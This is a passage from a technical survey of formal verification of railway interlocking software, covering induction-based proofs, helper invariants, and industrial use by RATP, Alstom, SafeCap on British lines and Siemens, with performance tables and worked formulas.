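One kind of false alarm shows why ordinary induction fails here. Suppose a section reads 011, meaning it holds a train's tail but not its head, while the next section is empty (000) and the head is nowhere else in the network. None of the collision or derailment formulas is true, so φ holds. When the tail moves forward, the first section becomes 000 and the second digit of the next section flips, giving 010, which counts as a rear-end collision. The solver has then found a crash involving a train with no head. A larger *k* may not help, because the headless train can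 stand still through many safe states while other parts of the network change.

Vu and colleagues excluded such states with a helper property called train integrity. Under this property, a train occupies a section without its head being there exactly when it also occupies the next section without its tail being there. The half-train breaks this rule because the section ahead of it is empty. With properties of this kind added to φ, *k* = 1 was enough for every network.

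The researchers had to work out these helper properties themselves, and they left automating the search for later. They could work them out because they knew what the variables stood for and that a train has two ends and no gaps. The numbers inside a trained neural network seldom have such a plain meaning, so helper properties for them are much harder to write.

### From one station to a whole line

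These are the results for five of the ten networks that Vu and colleagues verified:

| Network | Sets of points | Routes | Conceivable states | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini (invented) | 2 | 12 | 10³⁷ | 17 | 199 |
| Lyngby (invented) | 6 | 24 | 10⁷⁹ | 243 | 867 |
| Gadstrup–Havdrup | 5 | 33 | 10¹¹³ | 230 | 1,159 |
| Køge | 23 | 73 | 10³³² | 5,415 | 8,436 |
| Whole line | 39 | 179 | 10⁶⁵¹ | 19,678 | 23,413 |

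The proof for the whole line took about five and a half hours. The line has 10³¹⁹ times as many conceivable states as Køge alone, yet its proof took less than four times as long. Induction never lists the states, so their number is a poor guide to how long a proof will take. The researchers also planted errors in their models, and the solver usually found a counterexample quickly. When they removed a check on protecting points, for example, it found a run in which the interlocking moved points that were in use.

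Vu and colleagues then ran nuXmv, a successor of NuSMV, on the same models, with limits of 24 hours and 54 GB of memory. Its diagram-based search solved the two smallest networks but ran out of time on the third, which has only eight routes. nuXmv's own version of induction proved Køge safe in 148 seconds, much faster than the Danish team's tool, but ran out of memory on the whole line.

The helper properties also greatly sped up IC3, a nuXmv method that looks for such properties by itself. In the tests, IC3 solved the Mini network in 10 seconds with the researchers' properties and in 1,260 seconds without them. On Lyngby, it took 146 seconds with them, but without them it had no answer after a day.

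### Smaller models, contracts and sampling

Another way to limit state explosion is to keep only the variables that matter to a property. A tool starts with the variables in the property, adds every variable they depend on, directly or indirectly, and drops the rest. The result is just as certain, but how much this reduces the problem depends on the station. In the Danish model a train can enter a section only from a neighbouring one, so a property probably depends on variables from most of the network. When Vu and colleagues combined this method with diagrams, it failed on the same eight-route network as before. With a solver, it took 26,035 seconds for Køge, almost five times as long as their own tool, and ran out of memory on the whole line.

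Engineers can also divide the station. Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of railway interlocking*, cut the Belgian station of Braine-l'Alleud into two nearly symmetrical halves with 16 routes each. The halves meet at the platforms, where a train from the left must never meet one from the right. The interlocking prevents this with two locking variables per platform, which we can call *a* and *b*. Limbrée and colleagues gave each half a contract, a statement of what it guarantees to the other:

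- Left half: if a signal is clear for a route to platform 1, then *a* is false and *b* is true.
- Right half: if a signal is clear for a route to platform 1, then *a* is true and *b* is false.

The two signals can never both be clear, because *a* would then have to be true and false at once. A tool can check each contract against its own half of the station without loading the whole station. For four such contracts, all the checks together took less than 28 seconds, compared with 1,242 seconds on the undivided model.

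Cutting the station takes human work, because somebody must choose a cut with few connections across it and find contracts that are both true and strong enough. Progress was also possible without cutting. NuSMV's older search had given no answer for the undivided station after a day, but a version of IC3 that simplifies the model as it goes checked ten properties of it in 80 seconds.

In *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking*, Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues (2016) gave up certainty and instead simulated the same station with trains arriving at random, counting how often something went wrong. One run covers at least a busy day, with 1,440 train movements, and takes about 15 seconds. They planted six kinds of error in the site data, such as a missing condition for setting a route, and 100 simulated days were enough to reveal all six. One kind only blocked trains,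 so a proof of safety alone would have missed it.

Sampling is much weaker as evidence that no errors remain. Suppose we want to estimate the share of days with a violation to within ε, and accept a probability δ of being wrong. Cappart and colleagues use a standard bound on the number of runs:

*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 1%, this gives 26,492 runs, or about five days of computing. Even if every run were free of accidents, this calculation could not rule out an accident on one day in 200. Making ε ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs, or more than a year on one processor, although many processors can share the work. The estimate also holds only for traffic like that in the simulation, which included no broken-down trains or faulty sensors. Sampling can find mistakes in site data with little effort, but it cannot replace a proof where even very rare accidents are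 unacceptable.

### One proof for every permitted layout

All these methods examine one layout at a time, so engineers must repeat the work for every station and after every change to the tracks. Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi had tried in 2024 to prove a generic logic instead, though on a much simplified model. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, applied the idea to industrial designs from Italy's RFI. ("SRA" stands for "scheduler-restricted asynchronous" and describes systems whose components take turns under a central scheduler.)

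The proof covers configurations with any number of components, as long as they meet a list of constraints. Engineers then check each site's data against that list. In a route interlocking, one constraint might be that any two routes that share a section are each listed as conflicting with the other, as the Danish checker requires.

The method works because the components act one after another. For each type of component, a program analyses the code and derives a contract describing everything such a component can do in one turn. Dafny, a tool for proving properties of programs, confirms that the code obeys the contract. It then checks that a turn by any single component preserves an invariant of the whole system. If one turn preserves the invariant, so does any number of turns, however many components there are.

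The larger of the two railway examples controls when track workers may enter a line for maintenance. Cimatti and colleagues proved 25 safety properties of it, all of which forbid authorisation under unsafe conditions. Cavada, Cimatti and others had proved 21 of these in 2025 with an earlier version of the tools. Four of the 25 needed helper properties, which the researchers added by hand. With the contracts in place, Dafny checked all 25 in 497 seconds, while the 2025 approach took 16,708 seconds. The other example controls the colours of signals, and its one property took about 13 seconds to check.

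Neither example is a complete route interlocking, and a method that works for them may not work as easily for one with sequential release. No algorithm can find the necessary invariant in every case, so some designs will still need a person to supply it. The proofs also apply only to the Dafny model. The tools generate the C program for the real equipment from the same description, but Cimatti and colleagues have not yet proved that the program and the model behave alike.

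## Paris metro line 3bis: proving that trains cannot collide or derail

A proof about a model is worth little if the program in the equipment behaves differently. This matters more when an operator wants the proof to replace tests, as the Paris operator RATP did. In *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008) proved that the interlocking already in service on line 3bis, a short metro line in the east of the city, could not let trains collide or derail. In their view, decades of experience had shown that intensive testing was very safe but very expensive, so they extended a commercial prover to produce certified proofs that could replace tests when an interlocking is qualified at SIL 4.

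### Why RATP proves finished programs

RATP's interest in proof began with the train protection system of the suburban line RER A, which entered service in 1989. The supplier had finished its tests when a few specialists described the code mathematically and tried to prove it safe. They found dangerous faults that the tests had missed. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) reports ten, while the slides *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) give about 20.

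For the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, RATP made its supplier prove the train protection software while writing it. This software, which is not an interlocking, works out where each train is and brakes any train that goes too fast or too far. The supplier used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification and turn it into a program step by step, with proof obligations at each step. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) counts 110,000 lines of models and 86,000 lines of final code. A tool automatically proved over 90 per cent of the 27,800 proof obligations that the models generated, and engineers had to work through the remaining couple of thousand. The developers ran no unit tests on the proved code, and the paper reports that neither the later tests nor two decades of operation revealed a bug in it. Lecomte and colleagues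 work for CLEARSY, the company behind the B tool, but RATP also says that it never had to modify the software. RATP still drew up lists of tests to run on the finished program, as Boulanger and Gallardo describe in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*.

In 2001 RATP began to replace its ageing relay interlockings with computers. It tried to describe the interlocking rules in B, but the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew, and no supplier used it to build interlockings. RATP could not require B either, because only Alstom and Siemens used it at all and European procurement law forbade favouring them (Bonvoisin, 2016, *25 years of formal methods at RATP*). So RATP commissioned a tool, Prover Certifier, that could prove properties of a program the supplier had written in its usual way. Thales, which supplied the new interlockings, designed them as Petri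 nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as conditions are met. The partners tried out the approach on two lines, one of which was line 3bis.

### From an accident to the controller's variables

An interlocking program has only inputs, such as whether a track section is occupied, and outputs, such as a command to move a set of points. It has no variable for "collision" or "derailment", so Behnia and colleagues refined "no collision" and "no derailment" into more detailed properties about inputs and outputs, and wrote these in the prover's own language.

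Dmitrieva, who worked in RATP's software assessment laboratory, shows how this refinement works for the same type of interlocking. She first divides the accidents by cause. A train can derail because the points are moving, because they are in the wrong position, or because it is going too fast. It can collide with another train from the front, the rear or the side.

Her example is derailment on moving points. A signal stands in front of a set of points, and the stretch of track before the signal is its approach zone. Let Z mean that a train occupies the approach zone and Q that a train occupies the points. R and L are the interlocking's commands to move the points right or left. The first version of the requirement has two parts:

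- Q → ¬R ∧ ¬L
- Z → ¬R ∧ ¬L

The first formula forbids moving the points under a train. The second is needed because points take time to move. If the interlocking commanded them to move just before a train arrived, the train would reach them while they were still moving.

But the second formula is too strict. A train waiting at a red signal also occupies the approach zone, and the interlocking may have to move the points to give that train a route. A perfectly safe interlocking would therefore violate the formula. Dmitrieva's refined version counts a train as approaching only if the signal is green (G) or a timer is running (T):

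Z ∧ (G ∨ T) → ¬R ∧ ¬L

The timer appears to be for approach locking. When a signaller cancels a route, approach locking holds the points until an approaching train has had time to stop.

All the variables in the refined formula are ones the interlocking can read or set, so a prover can check it against the program. However, the formula mentions neither derailment nor the movement of trains. Getting from the formula back to the accident takes several environment assumptions:

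- Track detection reports every train in the approach zone and on the points.
- A train cannot reach the points without first passing through the approach zone.
- The driver stops at a red signal, and the timer runs long enough for a train to stop if the signal turns red in front of it.
- The points move only when the interlocking commands it.

If the third assumption fails and a driver passes the signal at red when no timer is running, Z is true but G and T are both false, so the formula allows the interlocking to move the points. If it moves them just before the train arrives, the train can derail even though the program has obeyed the formula. The formula also does not cover points that are still finishing an earlier movement when the signal turns green. A separate property must therefore require the signal to stay red until a detector has confirmed the position of the points.

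### How much of the railway to put in the model

Engineers can also state the safety property in terms closer to the accident itself. Breton and Fonteneau of Systerel, a French company with its own solver, recommend this in their chapter of *Reliability, Safety, and Security of Railway Systems* (edited by Lecomte, Pinger and Romanovsky, 2016). To rule out collisions, they require that no zone of track is ever reachable by two trains at once. To rule out derailments, they require that no train can reach badly positioned points, and that no train at full speed can reach a zone with a lower speed limit.

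These properties obviously rule out the accidents, but they require a larger environment model, because what a train can "reach" depends on how trains move, when they may pass a signal and when points can move. They are also harder to prove, and engineers working on British main lines have judged it impractical to prove directly that no accident can happen. Properties like Dmitrieva's refined formula are easier to prove, but people have to argue separately that the formulas together prevent accidents.

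The environment model in Paris had to cover people as well as trains. VERIMAG, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, worked with RATP, Prover Technology and the signalling supplier Alcatel on a formal model of a signalling system's surroundings, "including human aspects". Two VERIMAG researchers, Caspi and Raymond, co-wrote the line 3bis paper. Several of the same people later extended the proofs to degraded modes, in which trains run while some equipment is out of order (*Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes*, Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues, 2014). In these modes, an assumption that holds in normal operation, such as that track detection works, may be false.

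An assumption that is too strong can make a proof worthless. If the model prevented trains from entering the approach zone, Z would always be false. Dmitrieva's formula would then be true of any program, including one that moved the points at random. Breton and Fonteneau therefore build the environment model gradually. They examine each counterexample and add an assumption when the run could not happen on a real railway. Safety engineers oversee these choices, and an independent team then reviews the properties and assumptions. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, still warn proof engineers to watch for unwritten assumptions.

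RATP sees an advantage in this work because it produces an explicit list of the assumptions under which the system is safe. Testers also make assumptions when they choose which situations to simulate, but they don't have to write them down. A list is only useful if somebody checks it against the actual railway, and some assumptions of this kind have turned out to be false.

### Checking the prover's work

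A prover's result is not enough on its own, as Eisner had shown when her tool found that a formula was false after another tool had found it true. A modern solver is a large program full of shortcuts and is very hard to test thoroughly. An error in it could lead RATP to approve a dangerous interlocking.

The tool suite that Dmitrieva describes does not require RATP to trust the solver. When the solver proves a property, it records every step in a proof log, which a second program, the proof checker, then checks. Breton and Fonteneau, whose tools work the same way, explain that finding a proof takes complicated, error-prone algorithms, while checking one is fairly simple.

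The Little Yard, the toy program from the Dutch research, can show what a log might contain. The property is that signals A and B are never on together. The solver assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬A′ ∨ ¬CmdB′ | from the program's line for signal A |
| 2 | ¬B′ ∨ CmdB′ | from the program's line for signal B |
| 3 | A′ | assumed |
| 4 | B′ | assumed |
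| 5 | ¬CmdB′ | from lines 1 and 3 |
| 6 | CmdB′ | from lines 2 and 4 |
| 7 | contradiction | from lines 5 and 6 |

Lines 5 to 7 use one rule, called resolution. If a variable appears in one statement and its negation in another, the solver can strike out both and join what remains with "or". The checker only has to confirm that lines 1 and 2 match the model, that lines 3 and 4 are the opposite of the property, and that each later line follows from earlier lines by resolution. The check does not depend on how the solver found them. A log for a real station is far longer, but the checker can check each line the same way.

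A correct proof about the wrong model would pass this check. A translator turns the interlocking's program into HLL, a language designed for such proofs, and a second program, the expander, reduces the result to statements about true/false variables. If the translator dropped or added a condition, the proof would be about a different interlocking.

To catch translator mistakes, RATP translates everything twice. Independent teams write two translators in different programming languages, and there are also two expanders. Another program then combines the two models into one and adds the property that, given the same inputs, both always produce the same outputs. The solver proves this property by induction, and the checker checks the log of this proof too. If one translator makes a mistake, the proof fails unless the other makes a matching one. Where possible, one translator starts from the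 design and the other from the code generated from that design, so the comparison also shows that the code agrees with the design.

This means that RATP does not have to trust the solver or any single translator, but it still has to trust several other things. In Systerel's process, both teams work from the same document about what the programming language means. Independent experts review that document because a mistake in it could get into both translations. The checker and the program that combines the two models also have to be correct. CLEARSY's *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems* mentions a SIL 4 evaluation of the Paris proof tools, in which the company took part. The proof covers only the application program and its data, so the low-level software and the computer need their own safety arguments. Finally, checking cannot reveal a property that nobody thought to state.

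### Routine use on four lines

After the trials on lines 3bis and 11, the proofs became part of the safety case for new interlockings, the file of evidence that a system is safe enough to enter service. At first Thales carried them out, and CLEARSY helped RATP to check Thales's proof for line 1. In 2011 RATP took over the expertise, so that it could install and verify these interlockings without the supplier. Benaissa and other RATP engineers, in the same volume as Breton and Fonteneau, list six of them:

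| Metro line | Interlockings | Routes in each | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 67 | 2011 |
| 12 | 2 | 27 and 57 | 2012 |
| 4 | 1 | 38 | 2013 |
| 1 | 2 | 52 and 76 | 2013 |

Bonvoisin dates the line 1 proofs to 2009 and 2010. By 2016 RATP had installed 15 computer-based interlockings in all. The largest listed is about as big as the one at Køge station in Denmark, which has 73 routes.

RATP then applied the same approach to train control software, under the name PERF. Benaissa and colleagues say that the first use on a project costs about as much as conventional testing, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. Later changes to the software are much cheaper to verify, because the tools can repeat the proof. Replacing validation tests with proof cut total validation work by about 25 per cent. On one large project, the proofs revealed at least 200 potentially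 unsafe bugs before the system entered service. On another, they revealed a dangerous fault in on-board equipment 15 days before deployment. The supplier wrote a correction, and RATP verified it in time to meet the deployment date.

These are an operator's claims about its own method. The examples also come from train control, where programs are larger and their logic more varied, so we can't infer from them how many faults the proofs caught in interlockings. But RATP had little reason to exaggerate the bugs in systems it was about to run, and it kept investing in proof after losing interest in the Thales interlocking. It lost interest because ordinary computers would last 20 years at most and the software tied it to one supplier. Its next design went back to relays, of a new electronic type, and RATP began adapting its proof tools to read relay circuit diagrams. According to Blanc and Ordioni,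 the first such interlocking entered passenger service in 2018.

### Alstom's metro interlockings

Alstom had long used the B method for train protection, but it had never applied formal methods to its interlockings because their logic came from old relay designs. It tested them on imaginary stations designed to include as many situations as possible. By 2019 it had tried Systerel's solver on interlockings for several metro lines, including lines in Amsterdam, Guadalajara and Lusail in Qatar. As in Paris, the engineers proved finished systems and translated each one twice.

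To compile the list of properties, Alstom's engineers first asked which accidents the interlocking could cause or prevent, considering only its connections to the outside, not its design. They then went through its functions one by one and asked what would happen if each failed. They added a new property for any danger that appeared only in the second analysis. The final list had 114 properties.

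The engineers first searched for violations in longer and longer runs, correcting the faults they found. When long searches found nothing more, they turned to induction. The searches exposed three errors in the site data, one in the interlocking's rules and five in the environment model, which describes the railway and is not part of the product. Most of the data errors concerned flank protection, which means setting nearby points so that a stray train cannot run into the side of another. The error in the rules could cause trouble only in an unlikely situation, which testers might easily have missed. After correcting all nine errors, the engineers proved every property for every interlocking in the trial.

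A large metro network may have several interlockings, each responsible for its own stretch of track. Alstom proved each one safe separately, using assumptions about the neighbouring interlocking that Alstom then had to prove. This reasoning could be circular, with each interlocking shown to be safe only if the other is. Alstom argues that its rules for dividing up the track avoid the problem, because the two interlockings must meet different conditions.

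The largest station had 1,312 routes and 235 sets of points, over seven times as many routes as the whole Danish line from Roskilde to Næstved. The analysis took no more than 24 hours on an ordinary desktop processor. The two models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the tools, but it does show that by 2019 size alone no longer made a large metro interlocking impossible to verify. Alstom estimated that the proofs could replace the safety-related tests, about 30 per cent of all the tests an interlocking needs. The rest include checks that the interlocking does its job, which safety proofs do not cover.

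Much of the remaining work went into the 533 helper properties needed to prove the 114 safety properties. For each false alarm, an engineer had to work out which part of the design kept the real interlocking out of that state, and write that down as a property to prove. Alstom's engineers found this fairly simple for someone who knew the design, but waiting up to a day for each attempt was a burden. They built a tool to cut out a small part of a station, so that they could develop the helper properties there before running the final proof on the whole layout. A helper property that works at one station may still need revising if it fails at another with an unfamiliar track arrangement.

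## British main-line interlockings: checking signalling rules at industrial scale

In Paris, engineers started from collisions and derailments and worked down to formulas about the interlocking's variables. Engineers on Britain's main lines start instead from their profession's existing rules, called signalling principles, and check that each site's program obeys them. One such principle is that points must not move under a train. The best-documented tool for these checks is SafeCap, which researchers at Newcastle University developed with signalling engineers. Its developers, Iliasov and colleagues, reported in 2021 that they had used it on 26 British interlockings within two years.

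### Why Network Rail wanted automatic checks

Solid State Interlocking is the most common computer interlocking on British main lines, and two newer products, Smartlock and Westlock, use versions of its programming language. In this language, every set of points has a "free to move" condition, which lists what must be true before the points may move. In *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models*, Minkowitz writes that failures at working sites had put the railway into unsafe states, and that mistakes in these conditions were the root cause of every reported incident.

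Suppliers already had a second engineer read each program, and testers ran it on a simulator. But readers overlook mistakes, and testers cannot try every combination of events. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, therefore required its suppliers to use automatic tools as well. It then rejected most of the tools that industry and universities proposed. Some only ran more tests. Others used general-purpose provers, which required someone to translate the program into another notation and a specialist to run the proof. Network Rail doubted that this would be practical for large interlockings.

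Alstom, where Minkowitz worked, built a tool that runs the relevant parts of a site's program on one state after another until it reaches an unsafe state or runs out of new ones. The tool took a few minutes to check all the points in an interlocking of medium complexity, but a single set of points near the boundary with another interlocking could take several days, because trains can cross the boundary in many ways. SafeCap avoids this search by using induction.

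### Half a million small proofs

An engineer first redraws the site's track plan in SafeCap's editor, because most British plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files. SafeCap turns the plan into sets and relations, such as which track sections lie over each set of points. It then translates the site's program automatically. The program's language has no loops or recursion, so each block of code has only finitely many paths through it. Each path becomes one state transition, with a condition and a list of changes to variables.

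Minkowitz prints a typical block of code, which handles a route request. The block sets route 5 and commands points 2 to normal if the route is available and the points either already have that command or are free to move to normal. Each of these two cases for the points gives a separate transition. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) reports that the code for route requests alone produced 7,774 transitions at a site with 174 routes.

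Each signalling principle becomes one or more inductive invariants. Taylor (2019), in slides with the same title, gives one of the simplest. In words, when the interlocking commands a set of points into a new position, no track section over those points is occupied. In slightly simplified notation:

for every set of points *p*: command′(*p*) ≠ command(*p*) → tracks(*p*) ∩ occupied = ∅

Here command(*p*) and command′(*p*) are the interlocking's commands to the points before and after a transition. The set tracks(*p*) contains the track sections over the points, and "occupied" contains every section with a train on it. The formula requires that these two sets share no sections.

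Signalling engineers state the principle in ordinary English and then in a restricted English with fixed templates, which removes ambiguities. A specialist translates the result into logic for them.

For each invariant and each transition, SafeCap generates a proof obligation that the transition preserves the invariant. Suppose two track sections, AA and AB, lie over points 2. One of the transitions above moves these points if they are free to move. If the site data define "free to move" as "AA and AB are both clear", the proof is immediate. If the designer forgot AB, nothing in the transition rules out a train on AB when the points move, so the proof fails and SafeCap reports a violation. Network Rail's incidents came from mistakes in conditions like this one.

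A typical site has about 50 invariants and 10,000 transitions, which makes 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 proof obligations. The same site has roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with about 600 digits. The number of obligations grows only in proportion to the size of the program, since one more transition adds just 50. Iliasov and colleagues give figures for three projects, each with 55 invariants, which they ran on a PC with 16 processor cores:

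| Project | Routes | Sets of points | Signals | Transitions | Proof obligations (transitions × 55) | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 83 | 11,078 | 609,290 | 37 | 42 |
| Y | 64 | 29 | 92 | 4,462 | 245,410 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 84 | 112,560 | 6,190,800 | 265 | 67 |

SafeCap processed at least 16,000 obligations per second in each project. Most of them must therefore be very easy, presumably because most transitions do not change the variables in a given invariant. The approach depends on the program splitting into thousands of short rules, and a neural network does not split this way because each of its outputs usually depends on most of its weights.

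Project Z has only about a third more routes than project X but ten times as many transitions. Iliasov and colleagues found that a site's size is a poor guide to the work involved and that the structure of its code matters more. "Swinging overlaps" create an especially large amount of work. An overlap is a stretch of track beyond a red signal that the interlocking keeps clear in case a train brakes too late. A swinging overlap can shift to a different track when points beyond the signal move. Its code calls subroutines within subroutines, which multiplies the number of paths through the code.

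The prover sometimes fails to prove a true obligation. The logic SafeCap uses is undecidable, so no program can prove every true statement in it. In practice, the prover failed on fewer than one in 10,000 provable obligations, or at most about 50 at a typical site. The team achieved this partly by replacing general-purpose solvers with a prover designed for railway models.

### Four kinds of violation

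In the first trials, SafeCap checked data from five sites against 29 invariants. It found all 14 known errors, 12 of which the team had planted. The other two were real errors that other checks had already caught. Newcastle University says these two errors would have allowed points to move under a train. Neither was in data that a working railway was using.

Six of the 26 interlockings checked by 2021 were trials, and the other 20 were commercial work on live signalling projects. A check took minutes, while finding the same errors by hand would have taken weeks. People still had to match names between the track plan and the program, adjust the proof methods for some projects, and judge every violation SafeCap reported. Iliasov and colleagues sort these violations into four kinds but do not say how many there were of each.

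Some were errors that the designers had to correct, but others were intentional. In a siding, for example, trains may need to shunt back and forth without involving the signaller, so designers leave out the rule against setting opposing routes. They also leave it out where a train has to enter an occupied platform from the opposite end and couple to the train standing there. Nothing in the program shows whether a check was left out deliberately or forgotten, so a signalling engineer has to decide.

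A vulnerability is a violation that cannot happen now but could after a change elsewhere. In the trials, one interlocking set and cancelled routes whenever its neighbour sent a request, without any checks of its own. This was safe as long as the neighbour made all the necessary checks first. An engineer who changed the neighbour's program without knowing this could have made the arrangement dangerous.

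The remaining violations were false alarms, which arose because SafeCap's version of a rule did not match the way British engineers write their programs.

### How a safe program can fail a rule

Solid State Interlocking divides each route into sub-routes, each covering one track section in one direction. When it sets a route, it locks all the sub-routes at once. It then frees them one by one behind the train, as the Danish interlockings do.

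Suppose two sets of points always move together, and every route over them uses sub-route 1 and then sub-route 2. The rule is that the points may move only when both sub-routes are free. To save computing time, the program tests only sub-route 2. There are four combinations:

| Sub-route 1 | Sub-route 2 | Can this happen? | Does the program let the points move? | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
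| free | free | yes | yes | yes |
| locked | locked | yes | no | no |
| free | locked | yes, after a train has left sub-route 1 | no | no |
| locked | free | no | yes | no |

The program and the rule disagree only in the last row, which can never occur, because the interlocking always frees sub-route 1 first. But the inductive step does not exclude that row, so SafeCap reports a violation.

A helper property like the one for the route and its lock solves this: if sub-route 1 is locked, so is sub-route 2. Setting a route locks both, and the interlocking frees sub-route 2 only after sub-route 1, so every step preserves this property. Once SafeCap has proved it, testing sub-route 2 is enough to show that both are free. Iliasov and colleagues handle such cases by excluding from one rule the states that would break another, then proving the other rule separately.

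Each exclusion weakens a property, so a careless exclusion could hide a real error. The team therefore draws a diagram for each such principle to show which lower-level properties together establish it.

Shortcuts of this kind are common in British programs because processing power was scarce in the 1980s. In one case, Taylor and colleagues found that an interlocking could command points to move without testing whether a route had locked them, but only if it had also moved a different set of points against the direction of an overlap elsewhere. The team refined the property and proved the program safe, but an engineer changing the code could easily miss the connection. Taylor and colleagues recommend an explicit test before every movement, much like the repeated tests in the Dutch programs, and modern processors can easily handle the extra work.

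### Swansea's method at Siemens

Researchers at Swansea University had similar trouble with the Westrace interlocking, which engineers program in ladder logic. In this graphical language, each "rung" assigns a value to one variable, much like a line in the Dutch programs. *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, by James, Moller and Roggenbach, describes how the university's method moved into industry between 2007 and 2022. The industrial partner was at first Invensys Rail, which Siemens later bought.

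The first version used plain induction. When a proof failed, the researchers examined the counterexample by hand and argued that the real interlocking could never reach that state. James and Roggenbach (2010) report in *Automatically Verifying Railway Interlockings using SAT-based Model Checking* that Invensys wanted the tool to exclude such states automatically and to show how each real violation arises. The researchers therefore added bounded model checking, which examines every run from the starting state up to a fixed length. Any violation it finds is real, but it cannot rule out violations in longer runs. To allow longer searches, they first removed all rungs that could not affect the property being checked. This cut one program from 331 rungs to 60 on average, and another from 238 to 25.

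Siemens's version covers about 350 safety principles, drawn from railway standards and the company's own test objectives. Siemens has tried it on about ten interlockings with up to 12,000 rungs and 75,000 variables, and a full check takes about two hours. These checks have found mistakes that Siemens thinks testing could not have revealed.

However, 35 to 40 per cent of the properties, depending on the interlocking, remained undecided because induction failed on them and bounded model checking found no violation within a practical length. According to James and colleagues, a Swansea student named Bryant then tried IC3, which had performed poorly on the Danish models unless researchers supplied helper properties. On the Siemens models, IC3 decided every open property in less than a second each, perhaps because these models do not have to follow moving trains.

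Besides unreachable states, false alarms came from outputs that changed for a single cycle and then changed back, too quickly to affect the railway. Engineers can now tell the tool to ignore these changes, but James and colleagues advise them to study the counterexample carefully first. Other rules depended on what a neighbouring interlocking does at the boundary. The team wrote down their assumptions about the neighbour's behaviour and let engineers run the check with or without them.

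The Swansea group is also testing whether machine learning can suggest helper properties. Learning agents explore an interlocking's states, and a program looks for correlations between the variables. A wrong suggestion does no harm if a prover checks it before anyone relies on it.

Much of the work at Siemens went into integration and usability rather than logic. The team made the tool read Siemens's own file formats and describe railway objects the same way as the company's other software. It also built a user interface for signalling engineers and displayed the 350 formulas in a readable form so that other people could check them. James and colleagues say that Siemens's research team is now convinced, but the tool still lacks a business case and has not completed qualification. They plan to study what helps and hinders its adoption, so for now the explanations are largely the developers'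 impressions. SafeCap had an advantage because Network Rail already required automatic checks. It also hides the formulas and proofs from its users, which *Practical Verification of Railway Signalling Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents as SafeCap's main novelty.

### Explaining a failed proof

Engineers can correct an error only if they understand why the proof failed. The first Swansea tool could show only the final, unsafe state, which was less helpful than the whole run leading up to it. But a whole run is laborious to read, so the Siemens version lets engineers filter it for the variables relevant to the failed property. Alstom's tool saves the state just before the violation, which engineers can load into a simulator. SafeCap's report shows the relevant lines of the program and the relevant part of the track plan.

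Eriksson goes further and generates an explanation in railway terms. His method starts with the failed requirement and looks for the parts responsible. If "A and B" is false only because A is false, it keeps A and drops B. If both are true, it keeps the one with the higher "interest". Inputs from the track rank highest because they point to a condition on the railway itself. Fixed facts, such as which track belongs to which route, rank low. The method then replaces each remaining statement with its definition and repeats.

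In the example where Eriksson deleted tc1 from the formula for signal 21, this first gives three statements:

- Signal 21 shows "proceed".
- The route to signal 31 is not safe.
- The route to signal 33 is not safe.

Following the second statement through its definitions leads to the fault. The route is not safe because it is not free of trains. It is not free of trains because track 1 is occupied, and track 1 is occupied because tc1 is false. An engineer who looks at the formula for signal 21 will see that it does not include tc1. The other two statements are true but unhelpful. The route to signal 33, for instance, is unsafe only because the points lie towards signal 31, as they should. Eriksson sees no obvious way for a program to pick the right branch, because that would require understanding what the interlocking is for.

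### From advice to replacement

In the projects up to 2021, engineers used SafeCap only as an advisory tool and still did all the usual checks and tests, so they might catch errors it missed. Taylor and colleagues had estimated that even this use could save 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of preparing site data, because designers would find errors earlier. Replacing manual work with SafeCap would save more, but an error it missed could then reach a working railway.

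Iliasov and colleagues were therefore preparing a safety case in stages. It would first support using SafeCap to replace either manual checking or testing, and later perhaps both. The case treats the tool and the rules separately. For the tool, the main dangers are that it misreads the program or fails to report a violation. For the rules, the team traces each formula to a clause in the signalling standards. The suppliers who prepare the data would make the final decision.

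SafeCap's developers, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, later reported in *The SafeCap trajectory* (2023) that it had formal approval for use on the UK railway and that they had applied it to many commercial projects. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind SafeCap's proof obligations in Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. This supports the claim that SafeCap proves the right things, though it does not by itself show that the software is free of bugs.

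Approval to use a tool does not permit a supplier to drop manual checks, and nothing published by late 2025 appears to show that any supplier has done so. RATP replaced tests with proof only once it had its double translation and proof checker in place. SafeCap covers only part of what engineers must verify about a site's program. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) warns that unless everyone knows exactly which part, some requirements may go unchecked and others may be checked twice. It proposes a named set of properties for each purpose, since railways follow different standards and those standards change.

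### Proving rules or proving the absence of accidents

A program that obeys every rule could still let trains collide if the rules have a gap. But Iliasov and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to prove the absence of collisions and derailments in the strictest sense. Signals give drivers little information and little notice, trains brake at different rates, and some drivers pass red signals by mistake. Railways also allow some movements that signals cannot fully protect, such as coupling two trains. Experts wrote the signalling principles with these limits in mind, and the case for trusting them rests on expert review and two centuries of experience.

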